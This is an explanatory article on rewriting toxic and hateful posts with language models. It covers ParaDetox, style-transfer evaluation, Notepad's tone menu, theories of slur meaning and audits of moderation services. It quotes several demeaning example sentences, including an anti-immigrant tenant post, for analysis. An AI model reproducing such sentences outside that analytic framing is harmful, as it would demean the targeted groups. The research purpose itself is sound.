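# Rewriting hateful and toxic text in a softer style with language models: what is preserved and what changes in meaning

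## The idea of softening a post instead of removing it

Websites usually deal with abusive comments by deleting them, hiding them or blocking the people who wrote them. Style rewriting instead uses a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to restate the comment in a gentler style while keeping its meaning. Readers see the gentler version.

For *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) paid online workers to remove the offence from thousands of sentences such as "so why would anyone believe this moron?" One rewrite, "so why would anyone believe this person?", keeps the question and the doubt but removes the insult, which was the only reason the writer gave for doubting. Another, "so why would anyone believe somebody like him?", contains no rude word but still sounds slightly contemptuous. It is debatable whether either rewrite is still the same comment.

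The answer depends on which part of a comment is meant. A comment usually makes a claim that can be true or false (its propositional content). It also takes a position for or against something (its stance) and expresses a feeling with a certain strength (its emotional force). The first rewrite keeps the stance, drops the claim that the person is stupid, and weakens the feeling. Someone who wanted a calmer discussion would call that a success, but the person who wrote "moron" might disagree.

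### Toxic text and hate speech

Most research on softening deals with toxic text, meaning rude, insulting, obscene or threatening text that is likely to hurt people or drive them from a discussion. The last part of that definition comes from Perspective API, a free service that scores comments. Its introductory page, *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable commenting that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". This definition depends on a comment's effect on readers, so a toxic comment can be true and need not be about anyone in particular.

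Hate speech is text that attacks or demeans people because of a group identity such as race, religion, sex or disability. It only partly overlaps with toxic text. A driver who swears at a cyclist online has written something toxic but not hateful. A polite argument that followers of a certain religion are unfit to teach children is hate speech, though a program that looks for rudeness may find little in it.

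Toxicity datasets differ in whether they include hate speech. For an experiment on softening posts, Hasan, Soumik and Shahid (2026), in *From Notepad AI to Social Media*, used a dataset with the labels toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate, which treats hatred of a group as one form of toxicity among several. Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, collected toxic sentences in several languages for people to rewrite, but included only vulgar or profane wording and left out deep insults and hatred of individuals or groups. That choice is sensible if the goal is a set of sentences that people can clean up, but it means that some of the best evidence on rewriting concerns swearing and may not apply to hate speech.

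### Models, classifiers and embeddings

A language model is trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by repeating that prediction, with each new word depending on the ones before it. A prompt is an instruction in ordinary language, such as "rewrite this comment in a formal tone", and a prompted model does a task by following such an instruction, without further training for it. The new text often keeps the meaning of the old one, because modern models are good at following prompts that request this, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

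A classifier does a narrower job. It takes in a text and returns a label or a score, having learned from examples that people labelled. Perspective API, for instance, is a toxicity classifier that returns a percentage for how likely someone is to perceive a comment as toxic. (Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, so researchers who depend on it will need a replacement.) Logacheva and colleagues trained a classifier on about a million sentences and treated a sentence as toxic when the classifier's confidence was above 0.8. Its F1 score, which combines the share of toxic comments it catches with the share of comments it flags that are toxic, was 0.76 on test data. A perfect classifier would score 1, so toxicity classifiers like this one are useful but fairly often wrong.

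A text embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers compare two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. This cosine is one similarity metric, an automatic score of how alike two texts are.

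Embeddings capture rudeness as well as claims. Logacheva and colleagues found this when searching an existing paraphrase collection for pairs with one toxic and one neutral sentence. They kept only pairs with a similarity between 0.65 and 0.8, because pairs below that range were often not true paraphrases and pairs above it were either both toxic or both neutral. Removing an insult therefore tends to lower the similarity score, even when a person would say the meaning hadn't changed.

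### Changing the style and keeping the content

Computer scientists worked on this kind of rewriting well before chatbots, calling it text style transfer. Mukherjee and Dušek (2024), in *Text Style Transfer*, define the task as rewriting a text in a different style while preserving the content that does not depend on style. Their politeness example turns "Shut up! the video is starting!" into "Please be quiet, the video will begin shortly."

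Researchers usually judge a rewrite by three criteria, which *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) lists as style transfer accuracy (whether the new text has the requested style), content preservation and fluency. Detoxification is a special case in which a toxic text is rewritten as a non-toxic one with the same content. *MultiParaDetox* (2024) sets slightly more modest aims for it: a neutral style, as much of the meaningful content as possible, and at least the fluency of the original. Comparing fluency with the original matters for social media, where the original may not be very fluent.

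The word "style" is used broadly in this literature, sometimes too broadly. Alongside their politeness example, Mukherjee and Dušek give one for sentiment, in which "The food is tasteless" becomes "The food is delicious." This works as a demonstration of changing sentiment, but in a restaurant review it would reverse the verdict. If a positive attitude counts as a style, a model can do the task correctly and still produce a sentence that says the opposite of what the writer meant. They acknowledge that the line between style and content is often blurry, and they report a trade-off in the automatic scores, with content preservation falling as style accuracy rises.

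### From swapping words to prompting

Nogueira dos Santos, Melnyk and Padhi (2018) at IBM Research built the first neural system for rewriting offensive posts, described in *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*. Translation programs learn from sentences paired with their translations, but nobody had a collection of offensive sentences paired with polite ones. The team instead trained the system on unpaired collections of offensive and inoffensive posts. For Twitter, these held 58,642 offensive posts and nearly two million inoffensive ones.

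Their network rewrote an offensive sentence in the inoffensive style, and a classifier checked the result. Then the network had to turn its rewrite back into the original. If the rewrite had lost too much content, this reconstruction failed, and the failure counted against the network in training. Both checks are necessary because a program can preserve all the content by copying its input, and can avoid being offensive by answering every insult with the same harmless word.

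A classifier judged more than 99% of the system's rewrites inoffensive, but the same classifier had sorted the posts into offensive and inoffensive sets. The sentences were less impressive than the score. The network often replaced swear words with "big", which produced lines such as "what big century are you living in?" Nogueira dos Santos and colleagues wrote that their method worked when particular words made a post offensive, but they did not expect it to work when someone used ordinary words offensively.

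In *Civil Rephrases Of Toxic Texts With Self-Supervised Transformers*, Laugier, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) still trained on unpaired comments, but they started from a model already trained on general English, and their rewrites were more fluent.

ParaDetox supplied the missing pairs a year later. Logacheva and colleagues took 7,000 toxic sentences from each of three sources (Reddit, Twitter and a public set of toxic comments from the company Jigsaw) and asked three workers on a crowdsourcing site to rewrite each sentence. Other workers then judged whether each rewrite kept the original meaning, and a further check tested whether it was still offensive. Writers were paid only for rewrites that passed both checks. The dataset cost $811.55 and contains 12,610 toxic sentences with 20,437 rewrites. The *ParaDetox* page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models, offers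 11,939 of the toxic sentences for training, and the other 671 serve as a test set.

The edits in ParaDetox are light, and the dataset includes only successful rewrites. Both features affect everything researchers have since built on it. Workers made 1.36 changes per sentence on average, and the typical sentence shrank from 12.1 words to 10.4, so they were mostly cutting or replacing a word or two. They could mark a sentence as impossible to rewrite, and one of the reasons they could choose was that removing the offence would change the meaning. Logacheva and colleagues give the example "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?", where the content is itself the insult. Only about 60% of the 21,000 original sentences ended up with an accepted rewrite. When Dementieva and colleagues helped extend the approach to nine languages, the German annotators detoxified 1,103 of 3,521 candidates, less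 than a third, even under a definition of toxicity that excluded hatred.

General-purpose language models then made purpose-built systems optional. *GPT-DETOX* (2024) used prompting to detoxify text and measured the results on the 671 ParaDetox test sentences. *SynthDetoxM* (2025) used prompted models instead of crowd workers to write the neutral half of each pair. In *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a study of Tatar, the strongest existing methods available for comparison were four general-purpose models prompted in English: Claude, Gemini, GPT-5.3 and DeepSeek. Mukherjee and Dušek warn, however, that small differences in the wording of a prompt can change the output a good deal.

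Prompting also lets users request any style, whereas the IBM network could only move a sentence between the two styles in its training data, offensive and inoffensive.

### The tone menu in Notepad

Hasan and colleagues rewrote harmful posts in four styles taken from Microsoft Notepad, the plain-text editor that comes with Windows. In November 2024, Microsoft began testing a Notepad feature called Rewrite. Microsoft's *New AI experiences for Paint and Notepad begin rolling out* (2024) describes it as a way to rephrase sentences, adjust their tone and change their length. Microsoft built it to help people polish their own text, not for moderation. Its most relevant feature for handling abuse is a filter on the model's output, though Microsoft warns on its help page that the filter may miss some inappropriate content.

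In Notepad, a user can select a passage, right-click and choose Rewrite to get three variations. The user can pick one, change the settings and try again, or go back to an earlier version. A "Replace" button puts the chosen version in place of the original text. According to the news site Windows Latest (2024), the tone menu offers Default, Formal, Casual, Inspirational and Humor, and a separate menu offers formats that include marketing copy and poetry. When the site tried the feature on a short essay about dogs, the three variations differed only slightly. Rewrite has since spread beyond Microsoft's test programme and is still in Notepad, in a menu now called "Writing tools", according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft drops Copilot branding in Notepad for Windows 11 for everyone* (2026).

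These tones are an odd fit for detoxification, which aims to produce neutral text, because none of them is called neutral. The formal tone comes closest, since Hasan and colleagues describe it as structured, precise and objective. Their inspirational tone involves emotional uplift and positive framing, and their humorous tone involves wit, playful exaggeration or irony, so a model that follows either instruction has to add something the writer did not include. Content preservation is therefore defined here as the extent to which a rewrite keeps everything that the requested style did not require the model to change. By this definition, an inspirational rewrite can be cheerful, but it fails if it turns a complaint into praise.

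Notepad also leaves the decision to the writer, who sees every version and can accept one by clicking "Replace" or reject them all. A moderation system might not work that way. In author-side rewriting, a tool offers the writer softer text before the post appears, much as Notepad does. In reader-side rewriting, a reader chooses to have posts softened in their own feed while everyone else still sees the originals. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2025), in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, built a browser extension of this type for people with phobias, trauma or other personal sensitivities, and it marks each post it alters. In platform-side rewriting, the service imposes the change, and the writer may never have had the chance to agree to it. In the design of Hasan and colleagues, for example, a filter picks out a harmful comment, a model rewrites it, and users see only the rewritten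 version, with a notice attached.

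## Which parts of a hateful post can be softened and which cannot

Suppose two people post on a town's community page. One writes, "The bus didn't come again this morning and the idiots who run it won't answer my emails." The other writes, "Never rent to immigrants. They're filthy and they'll wreck the place." Both posts are rude enough that a toxicity classifier might flag them. A language model can soften the first post and keep the complaint recognisable, but it can't remove the hate from the second without changing what the post says.

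### Taking a post apart

Besides its propositional content, stance and emotional force, a post has a target, the person or group it is about. The writer also performs a speech act by posting it, such as complaining, insulting, threatening or giving advice, and one post can combine several of these.

The bus complaint claims that the bus failed to come and that the operator ignores email. The writer is angry at the few people who run the service and insults them, but objects to what they did rather than to who they are. A light rewrite would be "The bus didn't come again this morning and the people who run it won't answer my emails." This keeps both claims, the target, the stance against how the service is run, and the complaint. It removes the insult and some of the anger, although "again" and "won't" still sound annoyed.

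Strictly speaking, the softened version also loses a claim about intelligence, as it did when "moron" was removed in the ParaDetox example. But the writer wasn't really assessing anyone's intelligence, and the complaint doesn't depend on that claim.

The tenant post claims that immigrants are dirty and damage property. It demeans a group defined by where its members come from, urges landlords to discriminate against them, and expresses contempt. A formal rewrite might say that landlords should think carefully before letting to immigrants, who often fail to look after a property. This version expresses less contempt, and "often" slightly weakens the claim. But it still demeans immigrants and advises landlords to turn them away, so it is still hate speech. A model could instead write "Landlords should choose their tenants carefully," which hardly anyone would object to, but that changes the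 writer's meaning.

Many posts fall between these two. Someone might write that a landlord kept their deposit and add that this is typical of people of the landlord's religion. A model can keep the complaint about the deposit and cut the remark about the religion. That is probably the best available rewrite, but it changes the message because readers no longer see the writer's claim about a whole religion. So it makes more sense to ask which parts of a post a model can soften than whether it can soften the whole post.

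Threats and demands are hard to soften. "If that bus is late again, I'm coming to your office and you'll be sorry" is a threat. A polite version that keeps the threat is still a threat, and a version that asks for a meeting hides the threat from staff who may need to know about it. Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a similar case in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, from a rewriting system they built. The original message demanded intimate details about the recipient's body and promised to stop once it got them. The system replaced a slang word with a polite one and left the demand unchanged. Lai-Lopez and colleagues suggest that "Tell me about yourself and I'll stop" would have been better, since it neutralises the intent as well as the language. It does, but it also turns sexual harassment into something close to small talk, and the recipient would not know what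 the sender had asked for.

### Texts with no clean version

In *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024) use the term non-detoxifiability for the problem with the tenant post, where nobody can detoxify the text without altering its meaning. The ParaDetox workers could mark a sentence as impossible to rewrite for much the same reason, and one Chinese dataset excludes hate speech from rewriting.

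The definition depends on which parts of a post count as its meaning. If every part counts, even the bus complaint is non-detoxifiable, because the rewrite removes the intended insult. A model can delete a string of swear words without changing the meaning if only claims about the world count. Khondaker and colleagues used ChatGPT to make much of the decision about which parts matter. They gave it five hand-labelled examples, asked it whether pairs of toxic and cleaned-up texts meant the same, and trained a smaller model on its answers. Their system, an early version of DetoxLLM, warns the user when the smaller model detects a change of meaning.

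Khondaker and colleagues also found that a model trained on light edits does badly on some hate speech. They ran the rewriting model that Logacheva and colleagues had trained on ParaDetox on sentences from HateCheck, a collection designed for testing hate speech detectors. A classifier rated only 24% of the rewrites non-toxic, compared with an average of about 68% across seven test sets. Yet the rewrites stayed very close to the originals, with a similarity score of 98 out of 100, the model's highest on any set. Khondaker and colleagues attribute the high similarity to the light edits in ParaDetox. Such edits are enough for the bus complaint, but they leave most of the hate in many hateful sentences. One of Khondaker and colleagues' own models reached 90% on HateCheck by the same classifier, although that figure doesn't show how many rewrites kept a hateful claim in gentler words and how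 many replaced it with something else.

Replacement went wrong in one output from a system that Lai-Lopez and colleagues entered in a 2025 competition, in which teams detoxified the same texts in 15 languages. The system marks words that appear on a list of toxic terms, and a model then rewrites the sentence. If a classifier estimates the probability of toxicity at above 0.5, the system rewrites the sentence again. One input insulted New Zealanders with a phrase that began "a pack of" and ended in one of the strongest swear words in English, and the system changed the sentence to "New Zealanders need to get a mention."

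Only the target survived of the original's five parts. The sentence no longer insults anyone, and it's hard to say what it claims. Lai-Lopez and colleagues discuss it as an example of implicit toxicity and think the output retains an underlying stereotype. Neither seems right, because the input was an open insult and the output contains no stereotype that most readers would recognise. A simpler explanation is that the original contained only the insult. Without the swear word, what remains is "New Zealanders are a pack of", and the model has to supply the ending. "New Zealanders are unpleasant people" would have kept the claim, but it would still have demeaned a nationality.

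The same system invented material elsewhere. It turned "worthless scum like you" into "People like you can't keep vandalizing it", which adds an accusation of vandalism for no apparent reason. Its second attempt sometimes produced "Please be kind" regardless of the input. The average scores fit these examples. The competition's classifier judged 92% of the system's English outputs non-toxic, compared with 80% for a baseline, but their average similarity to the originals was 0.60, compared with 0.84 for the baseline.

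They count "You're wrong" as a successful substitute for "You're an idiot", but this is open to argument. In a debate about tax policy, it may be roughly what the writer meant. It makes little sense when said to someone who has just pushed into a queue, because that person hasn't made a claim. Whether an insult has a polite equivalent depends on what the writer was using it to do, which often isn't clear from a single sentence.

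### What a slur means

Slurs, which are words that denigrate people for belonging to a group, look easier to soften because most have a neutral counterpart that a model can substitute. *Inflammatory Language* (Lepore, 2024) discusses such swaps using a made-up slur from the Harry Potter books, "mudblood", which is an insult for wizards whose parents are not magical. The neutral term is "muggle-born". Philosophers of language disagree about whether a model that changes "Hermione is a mudblood" to "Hermione is muggle-born" has kept the meaning.

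Potts (2007), in *The expressive dimension*, treats describing and expressing as fundamentally different kinds of meaning. Words like "damn" and "bastard" express, and Schlenker (2007), in *Expressive presuppositions*, confirms that Potts extends the idea to an ethnic slur. On this view, Draco's sentence describes Hermione as muggle-born and, separately, changes the emotional setting of the conversation. Potts represents that setting with what he calls an expressive index, written

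⟨a **I** b⟩

where a and b are individuals and **I** is a range of numbers between −1 and 1 that stands for a's feelings about b. A range covering everything from −1 to 1 means that a is more or less indifferent. A narrower range means a stronger feeling, and a range below zero means a negative one. Before Draco speaks, the index might be ⟨Draco [−1, 1] Hermione⟩. The slur might shift it to ⟨Draco [−0.5, 0] Hermione⟩.

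One reason to separate the two kinds of meaning is that expressive words don't combine with the rest of a sentence in the usual way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language*, a survey of philosophical work on insults and slurs, discusses Potts's example "That bastard Kresge was late for work yesterday." It would be strange to add that Kresge is no bastard today because he was on time, since "bastard" expresses the speaker's hostility at the moment of speaking, even though the sentence is about yesterday.

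If Potts is right, replacing the slur with a neutral term is close to ideal detoxification, because it removes only the contempt and leaves the description of Hermione unchanged. Removing the slur but keeping the contempt would be much harder. Potts observes that speakers struggle to put into words what expressives mean, and a model would have the same difficulty. "Hermione is muggle-born and I despise her for it" conveys a similar feeling, but it turns an outburst into a statement that someone could dispute.

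The encyclopedia mainly criticizes the index for being too coarse. Saying "Here comes George!" in a contemptuous voice could lower the index as much as a slur would, so the numbers don't capture what makes a racial slur racial. Judging a rewrite only by how much negative feeling it removed has the same problem, since removing "idiot" might produce the same improvement as removing a slur.

Hom (2025), in *Inflammatory Content*, defends the opposite view, that the derogation is part of what the word says. In Hom's earlier work, as the encyclopedia reports it, a slur for a group N means roughly

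ought to be subject to *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ because of being *d*₁ + … + *d*ₙ, all because of being N

where each *p* is a form of harmful treatment and each *d* is a negative stereotype. Hom thinks that a society's racist institutions fix these contents, whatever an individual speaker has in mind. Applied to the fictional case, "mudblood" might mean "ought to be kept out of magic schools because of being stupid and untrustworthy, all because of being muggle-born". Nobody ought to suffer such treatment for being born to particular parents, so the word is true of no one. "Hermione is a mudblood" is then false, while "Hermione is muggle-born" is true. A model that swaps the words has replaced a falsehood with a truth, which can hardly count as keeping the propositional content.

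Hom supports this with a test about reporting speech. Suppose Draco says "Hermione is a mudblood" and somebody reports, "Draco said that Hermione is muggle-born." Hom considers this a misreport and infers that the derogation was part of what Draco said. According to the encyclopedia, the test doesn't show that the derogation is part of the word's literal meaning, because "what is said" can also include things that listeners work out from context. This is a fair objection to Hom's theory of meaning, but it matters less for a platform that rewrites posts. A service that prints the neutral sentence under Draco's name makes the same report and leaves out the same derogation, whether it comes from the word's literal meaning or from context.

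The usual argument against Hom is that a slur stays offensive when it is negated. "Hermione is not muggle-born" doesn't claim that she is muggle-born, but "Hermione is not a mudblood" is still offensive. If the contempt were simply part of what the word says about Hermione, "not" should have cancelled it. Hom answers that a listener has to sort people by the racist category just to understand the sentence, even when it denies that someone belongs to that category. The speaker also implies that the category is a reasonable way to divide people up.

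Lepore doubts that the offence comes from meaning at all. He points out that a slur can offend even inside quotation marks, where a word's meaning normally has no effect. A speaker can also say "Hermione is a mudblood, but muggle-borns are not inferior" without contradiction. Lepore concludes that the way people ordinarily say or write the word triggers the offence. His best evidence is a Chinese name for an ethnic group, Yáo, which writers can spell with either of two characters. Both sound the same, but one contains an element meaning "beast", and only that one offends. If Lepore is right, "mudblood" and "muggle-born" might be synonyms, and swapping them would preserve the meaning completely.

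Hom's reply, published in a 2025 volume, disputes each of these arguments. People can use "water" competently without knowing anything about its chemistry, so a speaker who denies part of a slur's meaning may not know everything the word means. Hom also mentions racists who use an ordinary, harmless-sounding word as code for a slur. The word's sound and spelling could not cause offence, so Lepore's account cannot easily explain what is wrong with using it.

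Schlenker thinks that a slur presupposes something about the speaker's state of mind, roughly as "John quit smoking" presupposes that John used to smoke. A neutral rewrite would drop that presupposition and keep the claim. Hedger (2012), in *The Semantics of Racial Slurs*, argues that slurs express contempt and describe nothing, so many sentences containing them are neither true nor false. On that view, the model added a claim to Draco's post, which had made none. Hedger's view seems too strong. As the encyclopedia notes, someone who calls an Italian by a slur for a different nationality has made a factual mistake as well as being offensive, which is hard to explain if the word describes nothing.

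A designer of rewriting tools doesn't have to settle this dispute. The accounts agree that the swap removes something but disagree about whether to call it meaning. The dispute matters most for short posts like Draco's, in which the slur is the only hostile element. But if he had written "Mudbloods should be kept out of the school," the swap would produce "Muggle-borns should be kept out of the school." On any theory of slurs, that sentence still calls for excluding people because of their birth.

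### Incivility and intolerance

The political communication scholar Patrícia Rossini distinguishes incivility from intolerance. Incivility is a rude tone, including swearing, name-calling and mockery, and people often use it in arguments that are otherwise worth having. Intolerance is in what someone says about other people, for instance that a group is inferior, should have fewer rights or doesn't belong. The bus complaint is uncivil but not intolerant. The tenant post is both, and its formal rewrite removes the incivility but keeps the intolerance.

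Softening works on incivility. This has some value, because immigrants who read the formal version don't have to read that they are filthy, but they still read that landlords should avoid them. The encyclopedia similarly distinguishes insulting from slurring. An insult causes offence, which is a psychological state that somebody has to feel, but a slur used at a racist rally derogates its targets even if none of them are there. Milder wording may reduce the number of people who take offence without making the post less derogatory.

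People may find polite prejudice easier to believe, particularly when its tone is measured. They may also be able to answer it calmly, which is arguably an improvement.

Researchers use the term "implicit hate" for hateful content that contains no slurs, insults or threats. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) lists stereotypes, sarcasm, irony, humour and metaphor among its usual forms. One example it quotes, from the ToxiGen dataset, asserts a direct correlation between the melanin in people's skin and their worth as human beings. The sentence contains no rude words, names no group and would pass for formal prose.

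Hateful claims can also sound kind. In *TOXIFRENCH*, Delaval, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 53,622 comments from French online forums and listed ways people express toxicity indirectly. One is "deceptive benevolence", which they define as masking a hateful proposition in a polite, rational or seemingly benevolent form. Another is microaggression, which covers apparently neutral statements that convey condescension. Elsewhere, the paper gives an example of condescension that is phrased as a compliment: telling someone that they speak well for an Arab. A model that looked only for rude words would find nothing to soften in this remark, and a model told to make it warmer might well produce a more enthusiastic version of it.

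Delaval and colleagues used the categories to guide the reasoning of GPT-4o-mini, the OpenAI language model that labelled most of the comments, and they report no separate error rate for benevolent wording. Their toxicity threshold also lets some demeaning claims through. One item, which another dataset had labelled toxic, is about an article on why girls are bad at maths. They accept that it spreads a misogynistic stereotype but place it below the threshold because it attacks nobody directly and incites nothing. They also place a sentence that swears about a bathroom below the threshold, which seems right. The maths example is more worrying because it demeans people for their sex. A classifier trained on these labels will miss such claims even when it works as intended.

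### What moderation software misses

The best figures on implicit hate come from an audit by Hartmann and colleagues, who tested five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. Each dataset was half hateful and half harmless. Civil Comments contains mostly explicit hate in fairly long comments. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) concentrates on implicit hate and stereotypes that people wrote. A miss is a hateful text that the service let through, and a false alarm is a harmless one that it flagged.

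| Service | Misses, explicit hate (Civil Comments) | Misses, implicit hate (SBIC) | False alarms (SBIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% | 25.1% | 12.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 1.8% | 22.4% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 28.1% | 42.0% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 25.6% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Perspective API | 20.9% | 55.0% | 21.8% |

All five services missed more implicit hate than explicit hate. OpenAI's service and Perspective missed over half of the implicit hate. Google's had the lowest miss rate, but it also flagged about half of the harmless texts, so it hardly distinguished hateful texts from harmless ones.

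Length doesn't explain the gap. The comments in Civil Comments are long, which seems to help the services, but HateXplain, a dataset of short and explicit posts, also produced lower miss rates than SBIC for every service. (All five raised a great many false alarms on HateXplain, at least 41%, so some of that success came from flagging nearly everything.)

Perspective API missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, partly because of where the threshold between toxic and acceptable was set. Given one hateful and one harmless sentence picked at random, it would score the hateful one higher about 83% of the time. Its scores therefore contained some information about implicit hate, but most of the hateful sentences still fell below the threshold. ToxiGen is partly machine-written, so the exact numbers may not carry over to real posts. A lower threshold would catch more hate but also flag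 more harmless text.

General-purpose language models tend to make the opposite mistake. On a test set from the French forums, GPT-4o caught 99% of the toxic comments but also labelled about 30% of the non-toxic ones toxic. That set mixes open and veiled toxicity, so the result doesn't show how well the model handles polite hate, and newer models may do better on both counts. Models also still struggle with cultural knowledge. One commenter used the name of a European nationality as forum code for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent, and GPT-4o-mini took it literally, explaining that the comment was comparing prices. Delaval and colleagues reasonably point out that a human moderator who didn't know the code would probably have made the same mistake.

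A service that softens only what a classifier flags would therefore leave much polite hate unchanged. It would also soften posts that attack nobody. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often reacted to just the name of a group, such as "black", and that they over-flagged replies challenging hate speech and slurs that the targeted group had reclaimed. A platform might therefore soften a post that quotes a bigot in order to disagree.

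Researchers also use toxicity classifiers to grade rewrites, where missed hate is harder to notice because it is counted as a successful rewrite. If a model replaces "filthy" in the tenant post with "often fail to look after a property", the toxicity score will probably fall because the most offensive word is gone, but the post still tells landlords to avoid immigrants. A lower score can therefore mean only that the model has turned explicit hate, which these services usually caught, into the implicit kind that they often missed.

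## How a prompted model rewrites a post in each of the four styles

In March 2026 the games platform Roblox began rewording players' swearing in real time. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) gives the example of a player who swears while warning a friend about a monster behind them. The old system replaced such a message with hash signs, so the friend would not see the warning. The new system can turn "Hurry tf up!" into "Hurry up!", and it notifies everyone in the chat of the change.

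That is about the easiest rewriting task, because the abbreviation only adds emphasis. Softening an insult or a hateful claim in a named style involves the same stages, but more can go wrong at each.

### From the filter to the screen

A filter first has to pick out the posts that need rewriting. Hasan and colleagues assume that the platform has one. Roblox uses small specialised models and passes uncertain cases to much larger ones, which handle context better but are too slow to check every message. The audit of moderation services found that filters miss polite hate and flag harmless posts. A model that receives a harmless post is still instructed to soften it, and may well change it.

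The system then puts the post into a prompt with instructions to use a particular style and keep the meaning. These instructions can conflict. For example, making a furious complaint uplifting changes its emotional force. A short prompt rarely specifies which instruction matters more.

A prompt can also limit how much of the post the model may change. Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, gave one model two prompts. One asked for a respectful and appropriate version of the whole sentence, and the other listed the harmful words and asked the model to rewrite only those. Thirty-one people compared the results for 60 texts. They favoured the freer rewrite on 39 and the narrower one on 15, with no clear winner on six.

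The narrow edits sometimes left the attack in place. When a text called somebody a waste of space and included a swear word, the model deleted only the swear word. It also changed "That was a dumb comment" to "That was a thoughtful comment", which turned criticism into praise. Freer rewriting could remove the accusation entirely. When a text called somebody a liar and a fraud, the model wrote that there might be a misunderstanding and that it would help to clarify the situation. Most of the 31 people preferred the narrow edit for that text because it still accused the person of "not being entirely honest".

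After processing the prompt, the model writes the new text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. If x is the prompt, including the original post, and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the rewrite, then the probability of the whole rewrite is

p(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of the next token given the prompt and everything written so far. These factors do not separate content from style. The model has no store of claims that it must copy into the new text, and it generates every phrase anew, even those that match the original. Rewrites usually resemble their originals because the original post makes matching words much more likely, but one odd word early in a sentence can lead the rest away from what the original said.

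Some older methods protect the content better. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) includes two in its comparisons, one that deletes toxic words and one that masks them and fills the gaps. Both leave the surrounding words unchanged, but they can't do much about an insult that runs through a whole sentence. In *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025), an unchanged copy of the original naturally did best at preserving meaning, though it didn't change the style.

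Most systems choose partly at random among the likely tokens, so the same post can produce different rewrites on different tries. This is presumably how Notepad gets its three variations. Safety training makes models highly sensitive to toxic input, according to *Text Detoxification* (2025), so a model may refuse to rewrite the post.

A careful system checks its rewrites. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method that generates several candidates with different amounts of randomness and ranks them, because strong controls can damage the meaning and weak ones can leave subtle toxicity. For *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025), people reviewed each draft and accepted it, corrected it or discarded the sentence. Human review works for building a dataset but would be impractical in a live chat.

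Automatic checks are faster. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *StyleRec*, had a model restyle sentences from YouTube transcripts and then convert each one back. They kept a pair only if both the restyled and the converted-back sentence scored above 0.75 for similarity to the original, which removed about a quarter of the data. A check like this is better at catching rewrites that change the subject than rewrites that keep the subject but change the writer's opinion of it.

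Finally, Notepad shows the result to the writer, who can reject it. Roblox shows it to the other players, who learn that the message was reworded but not what it originally said. The sender can still face penalties for the original message. Roblox admits that its rephrasing won't always be perfect, and the other players have no easy way to tell when it is flawed.

### Instructions alone and instructions with examples

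A prompt can contain instructions alone (zero-shot prompting) or instructions with a few worked examples (few-shot prompting). *HateRephrase* (Agarwal, Chen and Sastry, 2023) made an early comparison of the two. The models are now long out of date, but the comparison is still useful because it shows what effect the examples had.

The starting data were 3,027 hateful posts, each paired with a milder version written by a person. The basic prompt told the model to turn hate speech into non-hate speech by modifying only the hateful parts, without changing the meaning. If that was impossible, the model was to make the text less hateful. A second prompt added a definition of hate speech, a third added three worked examples, and a fourth also explained which words to change in each example.

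The table compares the basic prompt with one that adds three examples. Similarity is the cosine between the model's text and the human-written version. The fall in toxicity is the drop in the Perspective API score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Similarity, instructions only | Similarity, three examples | Fall in toxicity, instructions only | Fall in toxicity, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
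| LLaMA-1 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| LLaMA-2-chat | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Vicuna | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

When the prompt included examples, the three smaller models produced text that was less toxic but also much less like the human versions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored almost the same with or without them. These figures only partly support Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that prompts with examples work best.

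With examples in its prompt, LLaMA-2-chat had the largest fall in toxicity of any model, but two people who rated a sample of its outputs gave it 1.46 out of 5 for reducing hate, the lowest score of the four systems they rated. A text unrelated to the post can easily get a low toxicity score. Refusals would produce this pattern, though the paper doesn't report how many there were.

The same two people gave GPT-3.5's versions average scores of 4.47 for reducing hate and 4.60 for staying relevant to the post. The human-written versions averaged 3.50 and 4.30. This was a good result for a prompted model in 2023, but it is based on 30 texts from each system.

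The averages also hide how much GPT-3.5's rewrites changed when it was given examples. One post compared Islam to a cult and wanted the country not to accept it. Given instructions alone, GPT-3.5 produced a short lecture that took the opposite side, ending with a call for "understanding and acceptance in our multicultural society". With the three examples, it wrote "There are concerns about its acceptance in our country." This keeps the post's stance but no longer makes clear who has the concerns.

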